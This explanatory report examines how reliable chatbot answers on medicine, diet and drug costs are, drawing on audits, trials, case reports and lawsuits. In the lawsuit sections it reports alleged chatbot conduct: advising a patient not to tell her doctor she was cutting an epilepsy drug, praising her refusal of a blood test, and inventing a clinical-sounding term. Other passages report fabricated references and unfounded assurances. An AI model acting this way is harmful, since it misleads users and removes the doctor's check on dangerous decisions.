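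Jeukendrup, who helped write the paper, defends the method by arguing that fear, headlines and social media often shape real questions. That is a good reason to test leading questions, but it doesn't show how common they are. The audit's figure may be close to the risk for someone who already believes a diet myth, but the risk is probably lower for someone who asks a neutral question. The chatbots have also changed since February 2025.

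BMJ Group states that 29 of Grok's 50 answers (58%) were highly problematic, but this doesn't fit the paper's statistics. The five chatbots gave 49 highly problematic answers between them, an average of 9.8 each. Tiller and colleagues give Grok a z-score of +2.07, which corresponds to 15 highly problematic answers (30%), whereas 29 would give a z-score above 7. The 58% is therefore probably the share of Grok's answers that were either somewhat or highly problematic. The five chatbots did not differ statistically significantly in overall quality, so the audit is weak evidence for choosing one over another.

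The chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions. Both refusals came from Meta AI, on anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments. BMJ Group describes the answers as confident, with few caveats, but Ticong reports that many included a caveat or advice to consult a professional, from 28 of ChatGPT's 50 answers to 44 of Gemini's. Both descriptions can be true if a chatbot states a doubtful claim firmly and then ends with advice to see a doctor, but such advice doesn't show the reader which part of the answer to doubt.

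The researchers asked for ten scientific references with each closed question, and their median completeness score was 40%. No chatbot gave a fully accurate list for any question, and some references were invented. The answers were also written at a university reading level, which makes problems harder for many patients to notice.

### Google's search summaries

In January 2026, The Guardian reported that an AI-written summary above Google's search results had advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists told the newspaper that this was the opposite of what patients should do. The disease makes it hard to digest food and keep weight on, so patients often need high-energy meals. Those who lose too much weight may not be strong enough for chemotherapy or surgery.

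Google responded that some of the examples it was shown were incomplete screenshots, and that the summaries linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. But a summary can still be harmful when its source is reliable. A page about healthy eating may be right to recommend less fat for most readers, but the same advice is dangerous in an answer about pancreatic cancer.

Google removed several health summaries after investigations found inaccuracies, according to Medical Brief. The Guardian described the removal of summaries about liver blood tests, which doesn't show that Google corrected the dietary advice. The reporting identified individual errors and can't show how common they are.

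### The bromide poisoning

In the best-documented case of harm involving a chatbot's dietary information, a 60-year-old man replaced table salt with sodium bromide. His doctors describe the case in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Bromism is poisoning by bromide, which builds up in the body and affects the nervous system. It was fairly common in the early twentieth century, when many sedatives contained bromide, and became rare after US regulators removed bromide from over-the-counter medicines.

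The man had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment by removing chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. Sodium bromide also contains sodium, so the swap didn't remove the part of salt that health advice warns about.

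He went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. At first he didn't report taking any medicines or supplements. A blood test gave a falsely high chloride reading, because bromide can register as chloride on the test. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily for psychiatric care. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range (7.3 mg per litre). He recovered over three weeks in hospital and was still well two weeks after leaving.

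Nobody knows exactly what ChatGPT told him, because the doctors didn't have his conversation. They inferred from the timing that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. He said he had read that bromide could replace chloride, but the doctors thought the answer probably referred to another use, such as cleaning. It isn't clear whether he mentioned food to the chatbot or ignored a warning from it.

When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It said that context matters, but gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. This shows that the model could have given the patient the idea, but not that it told him to eat bromide. The answer was defensible as chemistry, but one question about the purpose might have prevented the poisoning.

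When Live Science asked OpenAI for comment for its article *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms of use, under which people should not rely on ChatGPT as their only source of information or in place of professional advice. The spokesperson added that OpenAI trains its products to suggest that people seek professional advice.

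Current chatbots may no longer make this mistake. In October 2026, for *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Sam Illingworth asked four chatbots the man's question and the five most common health questions that people ask AI. None suggested bromide. He judged the answers good but found omissions that a reader would not notice.

This was one writer's informal test, so it can't provide an error rate. The bromide case was widely reported in 2025, and the newer models may have learned to avoid bromide from that coverage without getting better at spotting other dangerous substitutions. A stronger test would use substances that have not been in the news. It would also include questions from people for whom the usual alternative is unsafe, such as a kidney patient who asks how to replace salt and needs a warning about potassium.

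## How reliable are the costs that chatbots quote?

Nobody knows how often chatbots give patients the wrong price. One small study checked the drug prices that models quote for whole countries, but no known study has compared a chatbot's figure with what a patient paid at the pharmacy. There is better evidence on why even doctors find it hard to tell patients what a drug will cost them.

### Why one drug has no single price

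Suppose a drug has a list price of $600 a month, and a patient's insurance requires her to pay the first $1,000 of costs each year (the deductible) and 25% of costs after that (the coinsurance).

| Month | How the cost arises | She pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The full price, because she hasn't met the deductible | $600 |
| 2 | The last $400 of the deductible, plus 25% of the other $200 | $450 |
| 3 to 12 | 25% of $600 | $150 a month |

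She pays $2,550 over the year, which averages $212.50 a month, though she never pays that amount in any month. A chatbot that quoted $600, $450 or $150 a month would be right for part of the year and wrong for the rest.

Her costs also depend on her other medical bills that year and when she starts the drug. If a hospital bill has already used up the deductible, she pays $150 a month from the start, or $1,800 over 12 months. If she starts the drug in November and her deductible resets in January, she pays $1,050 in the first two months and then has to meet the deductible again. Many plans have an out-of-pocket maximum, a yearly cap after which the patient pays nothing.

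The example assumes that the patient's insurer pays the list price, but insurers typically negotiate a lower one. Plans also differ in whether patients must meet the deductible before prescription drugs are covered. According to KFF's *TrumpRx* (2026), 61% of American workers whose employer plan has a general deductible don't have to. On such a plan, the patient would pay $150 every month. The question "How much does this drug cost?" doesn't specify which kind of plan she has.

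### Coupons, pharmacies and dates

Americans can also buy a drug without insurance, and the price then depends on where they buy it. In February 2026 the Trump administration launched TrumpRx, a government website with discounts for people who pay for brand-name drugs themselves. Its prices are supposed to match the lowest paid in comparable countries, where the same drug often costs less, but the government's deals with manufacturers are confidential.

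Two weeks after its launch, TrumpRx listed 43 of the more than 24,000 prescription drugs approved in the United States. Many more are available through GoodRx, a website that compares pharmacy prices and supplies coupons, and Cost Plus Drugs, an online pharmacy.

About half of the TrumpRx drugs (22) had a generic version. KFF found that 17 of these generics cost less at GoodRx or Cost Plus Drugs than the brand did with a TrumpRx coupon, while the other five cost more. KFF illustrates this with hypothetical patients who pay without insurance.

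| Drug | Brand, no discount | Generic | Brand with TrumpRx coupon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farxiga (diabetes) | $700 | about $350 | $181.59 |
| Azulfidine (rheumatoid arthritis) | $350 | $60 | $99.60 |
| Cetrotide (fertility) | – | $49.50 | $22.50 |

A chatbot that assumed generics cost less, as they usually do, would be right about Azulfidine but wrong about the other two drugs. An answer that gave only the brand name could be worse, because the reader might never look for a generic.

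Advice to use a coupon instead of insurance can also save or lose a patient money, depending on her plan. Terry, another of KFF's invented patients, takes Prempro for menopause symptoms. The drug costs $98.84 a month through TrumpRx, or $1,186 a year. With her insurance, she would pay $250 a month until she meets a $1,500 deductible, then a $30 copay (a fixed fee for each prescription). That comes to $1,680 over the year, so the coupon saves her $494. But if her plan covered medicines before the deductible, she would pay only $360, and the coupon would cost her $826 more.

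A TrumpRx coupon can be the wrong choice for someone who expects other medical bills, even when it is cheaper for one drug. Money spent through TrumpRx doesn't count towards the deductible or the out-of-pocket maximum, so the patient may pay more for a scan or an operation later in the year. Manufacturers offer separate discounts to people who use private insurance, and these can reduce a copay to nothing. Many plans refuse to count these discounts towards the deductible, although at least 25 states restrict that practice.

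Most TrumpRx coupons are not valid in California or Massachusetts, whose laws prohibit drug coupons when a generic equivalent is available.

Some prices change during treatment. In February, Wegovy pills on TrumpRx started at $149 a month and rose to $299 when the patient moved to a higher dose. A chatbot that quoted $149 would have been right about the first prescription, but someone planning to stay on the drug would have had to pay about twice that later. One of KFF's invented patients can afford the introductory price but not the later one.

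### How well do doctors do?

Doctors are also poor at estimating what a patient will pay. For *Accuracy of Physician Estimates of Out-of-Pocket Costs for Medication Filling*, Sloan, Millo and colleagues (2021) mailed a problem to 900 American doctors and analysed 371 replies. The problem described a patient starting a drug that cost $1,000 a month, and it included all the details of her insurance plan needed to work out the answers: a $2,000 deductible, 50% coinsurance for that drug, a $20 copay for cheaper ones and a $6,000 out-of-pocket maximum.

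| What the patient pays | Correct answer | Doctors who got it right |
|---|---|---|
| For the drug in January | $1,000 | 52% |
| For the drug in March, after meeting the deductible | $500 | 62% |
| For three cheaper drugs in March | $60 | 61% |
| For the drug in December, after reaching the maximum | $0 | 57% |

Only 78 of the 371 doctors (21%) answered all four correctly. The rest include doctors who answered "I don't know", which the researchers counted as wrong. The share rose to 26% when the researchers accepted a range of answers to allow for doctors who had included costs such as the insurance premium.

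A current chatbot could probably do this arithmetic, though no known study has tested one on the same problem. Getting the information is harder, because a patient at home would have to find and type in the plan's price for the drug, the deductible, the coinsurance rate, the yearly maximum and what she had spent so far. Doctors often lack this information too. Only a quarter of those surveyed could see any cost or coverage information in their electronic records, and they did about 10 percentage points better than those who couldn't.

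In the same survey, 69% of doctors agreed that they usually don't know how to answer questions about out-of-pocket costs. A patient who hears that from a doctor knows to ask the insurer, but a chatbot can give a plausible dollar figure without any information about the patient's plan.

### Tests of chatbots on costs

The only known test of drug prices quoted by models is a small conference study from May 2026, *Evaluating AI Models for Drug Pricing Analytics*. Dranias, Mujtaba and colleagues tested whether models could collect prices for a policy that ties American prices to foreign ones. They asked GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus about three drugs in the United States, Britain, France, Canada, Germany and Japan. They asked each question in three ways: vaguely, with a fixed answer format, and with that format plus some background on the policy. They then compared the 108 answers with prices collected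 by people.

The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 3 for accurate prices, correct units and traceable citations. Answers to the structured prompts scored about 2.11, 37.5% higher than answers to the vague prompts, which are closer to what most patients would ask. The structured prompts also produced the correct currency unit more often.

These results don't show how often the price itself was right, because the score combines price, units and citations. Separate improvements were published for units and citations but not for prices. Three of the four researchers work for a company, AureusIQ, and their abstract ends by mentioning the growing need for "robust model evaluation services", so they may have a commercial interest in the subject. Even a perfect score would only have shown that a model could find a country's price for a drug, and a patient there may pay a very different amount.

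A chatbot can also mislead someone about costs without quoting a price. Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, gave ChatGPT-5.5 the records of 80 patients due to have a knee replacement at two Chinese hospitals. The model had to list what the surgeon should check or discuss with each patient about costs. For example, a patient with diabetes may need extra blood sugar checks, and one who lives alone may need to pay for care after leaving hospital. The prompt ruled out cost estimates, reimbursement rates and out-of-pocket amounts, so the study doesn't test the accuracy of quoted prices.

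Before seeing the model's output, a panel of surgeons, a nurse and a health economist listed the points that each conversation had to cover. ChatGPT missed 86 of the 569 points (15%), and its list was complete for only 17 of the 80 patients. Almost half of the missed points concerned care around the operation, such as the extra treatment an anaemic patient might need. The model was good at finding conditions such as anaemia in the records, but it didn't always connect them to a possible cost.

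ChatGPT wrote 716 items, 39 of which had too little support in the patient's record. The researchers classed another 12, across nine patients, as safety events, meaning they could mislead a patient, create unreasonable expectations about cost or go beyond the model's role. In one case the model wrote that further cost increases were unlikely, although the patient had a severely deformed knee that could complicate the operation. In another it advised the patient to choose a cheaper implant, but the record didn't show which implant the surgeon planned to use.

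The omissions also varied between runs. When Ma and colleagues ran 24 of the cases three times, the model covered about 83% of the necessary points each time, but only 70% of the points appeared in all three lists, and 5% appeared in none. Combining several lists would recover many of the missing points, but it would also keep every false reassurance, including those that appeared in only one run.

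In this study, a surgeon would have reviewed the list before talking to the patient. A patient who asks a chatbot directly about the cost of an operation has no surgeon to check the answer, and usually can't supply a full medical record either.

Developers can instead give a chatbot the prices. *Enabling Episode-Level Transparency in Value-Based Care* (Kodan, 2026) describes a chatbot for finding doctors that was restricted to cost tables supplied with the system. The paper reports how reliably the chatbot kept to the required format, but not whether the costs matched patients' bills.

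### What would the recommended care cost?

A chatbot could recommend expensive care even if it quoted every price correctly, and the evidence on this is stronger than the evidence on quoted prices. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) describes a study in the journal NEJM AI that gave 24 AI systems the notes from 200 real outpatient and emergency visits. Each system wrote its own plan for each patient. The researchers priced the tests and referrals in the AI systems' plans and the treating doctors' plans at Medicare rates.

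Plans from 20 general-purpose AI systems cost $314 per visit on average, compared with $97 for doctors' plans, according to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026). Individual systems ranged from $209 to $599. The other four systems, which were built for medicine, were similarly expensive, with plans that cost 2.7 to 3.5 times as much as the doctors'.

Extra tests and specialist referrals each made up about half of the difference. Doctors had ordered no tests in about two thirds of the visits. TechTarget reports that the models added tests in 45% to 79% of those visits, depending on the system. Stanford Health Policy says less precisely that every AI system recommended testing in them. Many of the added tests were standard blood tests, such as a cholesterol panel or a thyroid test.

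The systems also recommended about twice as many new medicines as the doctors, 1.14 per visit compared with 0.59. The $314 covers only tests and referrals, so the extra medicines would add to the difference.

Yesil (2026), in *AI Medical Suggestions Cost Triple Human Doctors*, reports that a prompt to be aware of costs reduced the AI plans from 3.2 times the cost of the doctors' plans to 2.5 times (roughly $240 per visit). A stronger prompt, which asked for as little care as was safe, reduced them to 1.4 times (roughly $135). Much of the excess therefore seems to come from the systems' default behavior rather than an inability to plan cheaper care. But few patients would think to add such an instruction, and the study didn't follow any patients to see whether the cheaper plans were as safe.

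The doctors' plans are also an imperfect standard. Nearly a fifth of the AI plans included something that clinical guidelines support but the doctor had left out. But the doctors had examined the patients, while the systems had only the notes. A doctor might not order a blood test because the patient looks well, and that reason may never be written down.

Healio's *Overly cautious ChatGPT inaccurate at prescribing correct treatment* (2024) reports a study of emergency visits in which ChatGPT was more likely than doctors to recommend unnecessary X-rays and antibiotics.

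Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites contrary research in which AI chose tests more cost-consciously than doctors, including a "diagnostic orchestrator" that was more accurate at lower cost. The results don't necessarily conflict, because a system designed to pick the most useful next test in a difficult case has a different task from a general chatbot that writes a plan for a routine visit, where often no tests are needed.

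The NEJM AI figures don't measure what patients would pay. They use Medicare's rates, which are not the prices for privately insured or uninsured people, and a patient can't order most of these tests without a clinician. The effect on a patient's own costs would depend on whether the doctor agreed to the extra tests and whether the patient had met the deductible.

### When the quoted price is wrong

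No known study has followed patients who relied on a chatbot's price, so the harms described here are inferences. A patient could give up a treatment they could afford because the quoted price was too high, or start one because the quote was too low and then face a bill they can't pay.

If a chatbot gives a drug's list price of $600 a month, the patient may expect to pay $7,200 a year, nearly three times her real cost of $2,550. She might then decide not to fill the prescription, and no pharmacist or insurer would have a reason to correct her.

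If the chatbot says $150 a month, the patient will expect to pay $1,800 a year. She will actually owe $750 more, all of it in the first two months. Someone who could manage the yearly total might still be unable to pay $600 in January. She would at least discover the mistake at the pharmacy counter, before paying. With an operation or a scan, the bill often comes after the care, when it is too late to choose something cheaper.

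Unexpected medicine costs are already common without AI. *Patient Perspectives on Health Insurance Design* (Doherty, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 146 insured Americans with chronic diseases. For 58%, the actual cost of their medicines had differed from what they expected. Over the previous year, 13% had taken on debt to pay for medicines, and 15% had abandoned a medicine, most often because of its cost. Only 23% remembered a doctor mentioning cost when discussing a new medicine, while 86% remembered hearing about its benefits.

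The survey doesn't show that wrong estimates caused the debt or the abandoned treatment, since a patient can know a price exactly and still be unable to pay it. The participants also came from a patient panel run by Johnson & Johnson, whose employees wrote most of the paper. As a drug company, it has an interest in how insurers charge for medicines. But the survey does suggest why people would ask a chatbot for a price. Almost a quarter of respondents had never managed to find out what a medicine would cost before getting it. One participant said that their insurer's own cost estimator either couldn't give a figure for their medicines or gave a wrong one.

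A chatbot could help a patient even without giving a price, by explaining how a deductible works and telling her what to ask her insurer.

### Contesting a bill

Chatbots may be more useful after the bill arrives, because the patient can then upload a document that shows the amount and the charges. The Miami Herald's *Patients are using chatbots to fight medical bills, with mixed results*, a 2026 report from The New York Times, describes a woman whom a collections agency pursued for $22,604 after an emergency department visit. The hospital had wrongly recorded her as uninsured. She and her partner, Walter Kerr, had already complained, but the hospital's parent company had removed only one medication charge.

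Kerr then gave the bill and medical records to Claude, which suggested that the hospital might have broken rules on debt and insurance. He used many of its arguments in a letter to executives, and soon afterwards the hospital cancelled the whole debt.

Some of those arguments were wrong. A legal aid lawyer who reviewed a summary of the dispute said that Claude had misunderstood the laws it cited, some of which applied to insurers or debt collectors and not to hospitals, and had missed other options open to the couple. The hospital said it dropped the debt after learning of the updated information, so correcting its own clerical error may have mattered more than the legal case. Kerr still said that the chatbot's suggestions had encouraged the couple to keep going.

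An error in a complaint letter is also less dangerous than an error in a dose. Hospital staff will check the claims before they cancel any charges, and a patient whose argument fails usually still owes the same amount. The main risks are wasted time, a missed alternative and lost privacy, since the US health privacy law that binds hospitals and insurers doesn't cover chatbot companies.

Other patients in the report got less help. Michelle Maziar asked ChatGPT how to recover $3,140 that her insurer owed her for fertility care. It mostly suggested things she had already tried, or contacting the state insurance commissioner. Contacting the commissioner would not have worked, because her former employer, the city of Atlanta, funded its own health plan. ChatGPT hadn't asked who ran the plan. Joel Bachar asked it in late 2024 why his insurance had covered so little of an MRI scan, got no useful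 suggestions and paid the remaining $1,170. When he repeated the question recently, a newer version suggested asking for a discount in return for quick payment. It also told him that the insurer had applied his benefits correctly, although it didn't have enough information to know.

These are individual stories, and nobody has published a success rate. Kerr has since helped other people use chatbots to contest their bills. Some of them gave up, and others are still waiting for an answer.

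## What happens when people act on these answers?

Some people have come to serious harm after consulting a chatbot about medicines or food, but nobody knows how often this happens. The evidence is one large trial with invented illnesses, one hospital experiment with real patients, a few tests of trust and a handful of individual cases, most of them undecided lawsuits. No known study has followed people after a chatbot gave them a wrong dose, diet or price to see what they did next.

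### From a wrong detail to harm

Several things have to happen before a wrong detail hurts anyone, and a different kind of evidence bears on each.

| Step | What could stop the harm | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The person reads the detail | The chatbot leaves it out | Audits of answers |
| They believe it | They know better or check another source | Trust experiments |
| They have the means to act | They have no pills, prescription or money | Individual cases |
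| They act | They have second thoughts | User trials, individual cases |
| Nobody intervenes | A doctor, pharmacist or relative notices | The hospital experiment, individual cases |

The risk depends greatly on whether someone catches the mistake in time, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose 1,000 people read the same dangerous dose. If 70% believe it, 30% of the believers have the medicine at home and half of those take it, 105 people take that dose. If someone catches the mistake in time for four out of five of them, 21 remain at risk. But if the chatbot also persuades people to hide what they are doing from their doctor, and nobody else notices, all 105 remain at risk.

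### The Nature Medicine trial

The largest test of how the public uses chatbots for medical decisions appeared in Nature Medicine in February 2026. Researchers led by the University of Oxford worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, from a common cold to a bleed on the brain. They randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Each participant had to identify a likely condition and choose what to do next, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor.

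The researchers also tested the models on the scenarios without human participants. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, which includes the publisher's press release, gives both sets of results.

| | Relevant condition identified | Correct next step chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure.

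The two columns show different problems. The models could identify nearly all the conditions, so most of that knowledge was lost somewhere between the model and the person. But even on their own, the models chose the wrong next step in more than four cases out of ten, which better communication would not have fixed.

The researchers studied about 30 of the conversations closely. Participants often gave incomplete or wrong information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) adds that small changes in a question could produce very different answers, and that users struggled to tell good suggestions from bad ones in the same reply. Some people misunderstood or ignored the advice, according to AFP's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026).

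In one scenario, the patient had a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) describes two participants who reported a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One called the headache the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly sent them to hospital. The other called it "terrible", and the chatbot suggested lying down in a dark room. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) reports that the chatbot told the second person to take aspirin and stay at home. Aspirin reduces clotting, so it would be a particularly bad choice for someone with a bleed.

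A doctor would probably have asked how suddenly the headache started. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what a patient first says and what a clinician needs to know. It cites an old study of how doctors close this gap. For 66 of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's own account matched the one they finally accepted.

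The trial measured decisions about invented illnesses, so it can't show effects on anyone's health. Real patients know their own symptoms and can answer more questions about them, although they may also be frightened or in pain. Participants also didn't have to act on a drug name, diet or price, so the results are better evidence about how the public uses chatbots in general than about how much harm any of these details causes.

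OpenAI responded that the trial had tested an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since fixed some of the problems, Riddle reports. That is a fair objection to the exact percentages, but improving a model's medical knowledge would not help a person who doesn't know which symptoms to mention, unless the model also prompts for them.

### When a chatbot plays down an emergency

A chatbot can also remove the last protection, a doctor, by telling someone they don't need one. A team that included Girish Nadkarni of Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, on written cases. Riddle reports that ChatGPT Health treated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. It recognised textbook emergencies, but in more complicated cases it often misjudged how long a patient could wait. In one, it failed to send a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up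 of acid in the blood, to the emergency department.

Its advice also changed when the case mentioned that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* gives an odds ratio of 11.7 for a change in borderline cases, mostly towards less urgent care. If the chance of a change were 10% without that opinion (an invented starting point), this ratio would raise it to about 57%. The plausible range for the ratio is wide, from 3.7 to 36.6.

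OpenAI said this study did not represent how people really use ChatGPT. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gives that objection some support. Its researchers sent other models realistic patient messages, without the fixed answer options and instructions of a formal test, and found that the format affected how often models appeared to fail. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region, so it is unclear whether the 52% figure for that product holds in ordinary use.

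### Do people believe wrong medical advice?

Experiments suggest that people often accept poor advice, though not always as readily as good advice. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four doctors rated 56% of the AI answers as highly accurate and 44% as less accurate. In the main experiment, about 100 people read a mix of doctors' and AI answers without knowing who had written each one.

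| | Doctor's answer | Accurate AI answer | Less accurate AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who considered it valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Willingness to follow it, from 1 to 5 | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Readers rated the less accurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, with no statistically significant difference in their willingness to follow the advice. In another experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer and were right about half the time. They were about as confident in their wrong guesses as in their correct ones.

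In a third experiment, labeling accurate AI answers as a doctor's work made people trust them more, but it made no clear difference to trust in the less accurate ones.

These results are weaker evidence of danger than the paper's title suggests. An answer could count as less accurate if most of the doctors marked it "maybe", so the less accurate group includes doubtful answers as well as false ones. The participants were pretending to be patients and risked nothing by saying they would follow the advice. It matters less that GPT-3 is long obsolete, because the experiment tested readers' judgement more than it tested the model.

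Medical training only partly helps people reject a chatbot's incorrect advice. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested community health workers in India, who advise families and refer them to clinics. In straightforward scenarios, they followed 84.7% of a chatbot's correct advice and 58.7% of its incorrect advice. More experienced and educated workers seemed less likely to follow the incorrect advice. With one version of the chatbot, Health-Dept-Bot, workers accepted 90.5% of the correct advice and only 9.1% of the incorrect advice. The way a chatbot presents advice can therefore affect whether people catch an error, at least if they already know something about the subject.

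*Tailored to you* (2026) cites research by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on subjects including health. It also cites an experiment on moral advice in which people rarely adopted advice with bad justifications. That finding is less reassuring for medicines, because an AI can give a plausible reason for a wrong dose.

### An experiment with real patients

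The best evidence on real medical care comes from a public hospital in Sichuan, China. For *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered a chatbot to about half of the patients who booked appointments online with 117 doctors in June and early July 2025. They analysed 11,666 visits. Patients used the chatbot before 17% of the visits for which the hospital offered it.

The chatbot raised general medicines in 58.9% of its replies, while patients mentioned them in 11.4% of their messages. It usually added a warning, for example about side effects or the risks of self-medication. When it discussed tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time.

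Patients' treatment then changed in the same direction. Among those offered the chatbot, the share of visits that ended in a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and the share that included a test rose by 2.7 points, from 23%. Most patients ignored the offer, so the effect on those who used it must have been larger. Chen and colleagues estimate that for these patients, prescriptions fell by 27 points and tests rose by 16 points.

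The effects were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' input. A doctor is therefore not a fully independent check on a chatbot, because patients can bring its advice into the consultation, which could help or harm them. Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe, and antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicines accounted for part of the fall in prescribing. But the researchers couldn't rule out that some patients missed a drug they needed.

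The study found no sign of worse short-term results. Patients offered the chatbot were slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, though this may reflect a change in when they sought care rather than better health. In a survey, they also reported less intention to follow their doctor's advice, but only 13% of patients responded, so that finding is less certain than the hospital records. The study didn't assess whether the chatbot's statements were correct, so it can't show what happens after a wrong one.

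### The death of Bowen Wan

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, died in February 2026 after reducing her dose of lamotrigine, a drug that prevents epileptic seizures. Her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 27 October.

Wan had had epilepsy since she was young. Dupré reports that her medicines became less effective around 2021 and she began to have seizures almost daily (*Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, 2026). She went on leave from her job at Amazon and mostly stayed at home. Starting in 2023, she came to treat ChatGPT as a friend. In 2025 she averaged more than 1,500 messages a week, according to The New York Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026).

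Amazon then told her it was eliminating her job. According to the complaint, she worried that lamotrigine was affecting her speech and wanted to speak more fluently in job interviews. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) gives the fullest summary of the allegations. The table separates them from messages reporters have quoted.

| Claim | Basis |
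|---|---|
| ChatGPT agreed that Wan could cut her antidepressant pills herself without telling her doctor | Messages quoted in The New York Times |
| GPT-4o gave her a plan to reduce lamotrigine from 400 mg a day to zero in about 25 days, starting on 16 January | The parents' complaint |
| ChatGPT advised her not to tell her doctor about the reduction before an appointment on 29 January | The parents' complaint |
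| She declined a blood test for lamotrigine, and ChatGPT praised the decision | The parents' complaint |
| She died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy | The medical examiner's finding, as stated in the complaint |
| The reduction contributed to her death | The parents' allegation, which no court has tested |

In the quoted messages about the antidepressant, ChatGPT described changing a dose on one's own as a "self-initiated dosage adjustment" that some doctors tolerate. Several medical professionals told The New York Times they had never heard of the term. An invented clinical-sounding term can make a risky idea look like an established practice, and Wan would have had trouble finding a source that contradicted it.

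The alleged lamotrigine plan is harder to fault on its timing alone. The US label for Lamictal, a brand of lamotrigine, warns that stopping suddenly may increase seizures and recommends reducing the dose over at least two weeks, by about half each week. The 25-day plan was longer than that minimum, so someone who checked only the number of days against the label could have concluded that the plan was safe. But the label covers how to stop the drug once a patient and doctor have decided to do so, and that doesn't make it safe for someone with frequent seizures to go without it.

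If the complaint is accurate, Wan's case included every step from the chatbot's answer to harm. She trusted the chatbot, already had the pills and could reduce the dose by taking fewer. A doctor had a chance to intervene at the appointment on 29 January, about two weeks into the reduction. A blood test might have shown the falling drug level even if she had said nothing.

According to the complaint, her lamotrigine level after death was 0.64 micrograms per millilitre, about a fifth of the lower limit of the laboratory's usual range (3 to 14). That fits the account that she had greatly reduced the drug, but it doesn't prove that the reduction killed her. Frequent seizures are a risk factor for sudden death in epilepsy, and hers had been poorly controlled for years. She might have died at her full dose, though removing a drug that suppresses seizures would be expected to raise the risk.

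OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about a day after she died. The parents want damages and court-ordered changes to how ChatGPT handles medical advice. Their eight claims include negligence, product liability and wrongful death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they also argue ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it designed the schedule. No court had ruled on the claims when the press reported the suit in late October.

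### The Florida and California lawsuits

Two other suits make similar arguments. Their labels, "Florida" and "California", are slightly misleading, because the man from Florida sued in California, and a man in Washington state brought the suit that relies on California law.

The first plaintiff, a 55-year-old former pastor named Scott Winters, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 22 July 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports his claim that the advice often came with spiritual guidance. One message attributed to the chatbot reads "God did not design your body to endlessly fail",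 according to Jezebel's *OpenAI Faces Its First Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Offering Near-Deadly Medical Advice* (2026). The message contains no claim a reader could check, but it could still persuade a religious man to delay seeking treatment.

Winters argues that ChatGPT went beyond giving information and practised medicine without a licence, and that OpenAI put engagement and profit ahead of public safety. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals.

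In the second suit, David Rosenthal, 39, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines, instructed him on dosage and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports that he went into hospital with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting the chatbot. The timing doesn't establish whether bad advice made him ill or he turned to ChatGPT because he was already becoming ill, and both could be true.

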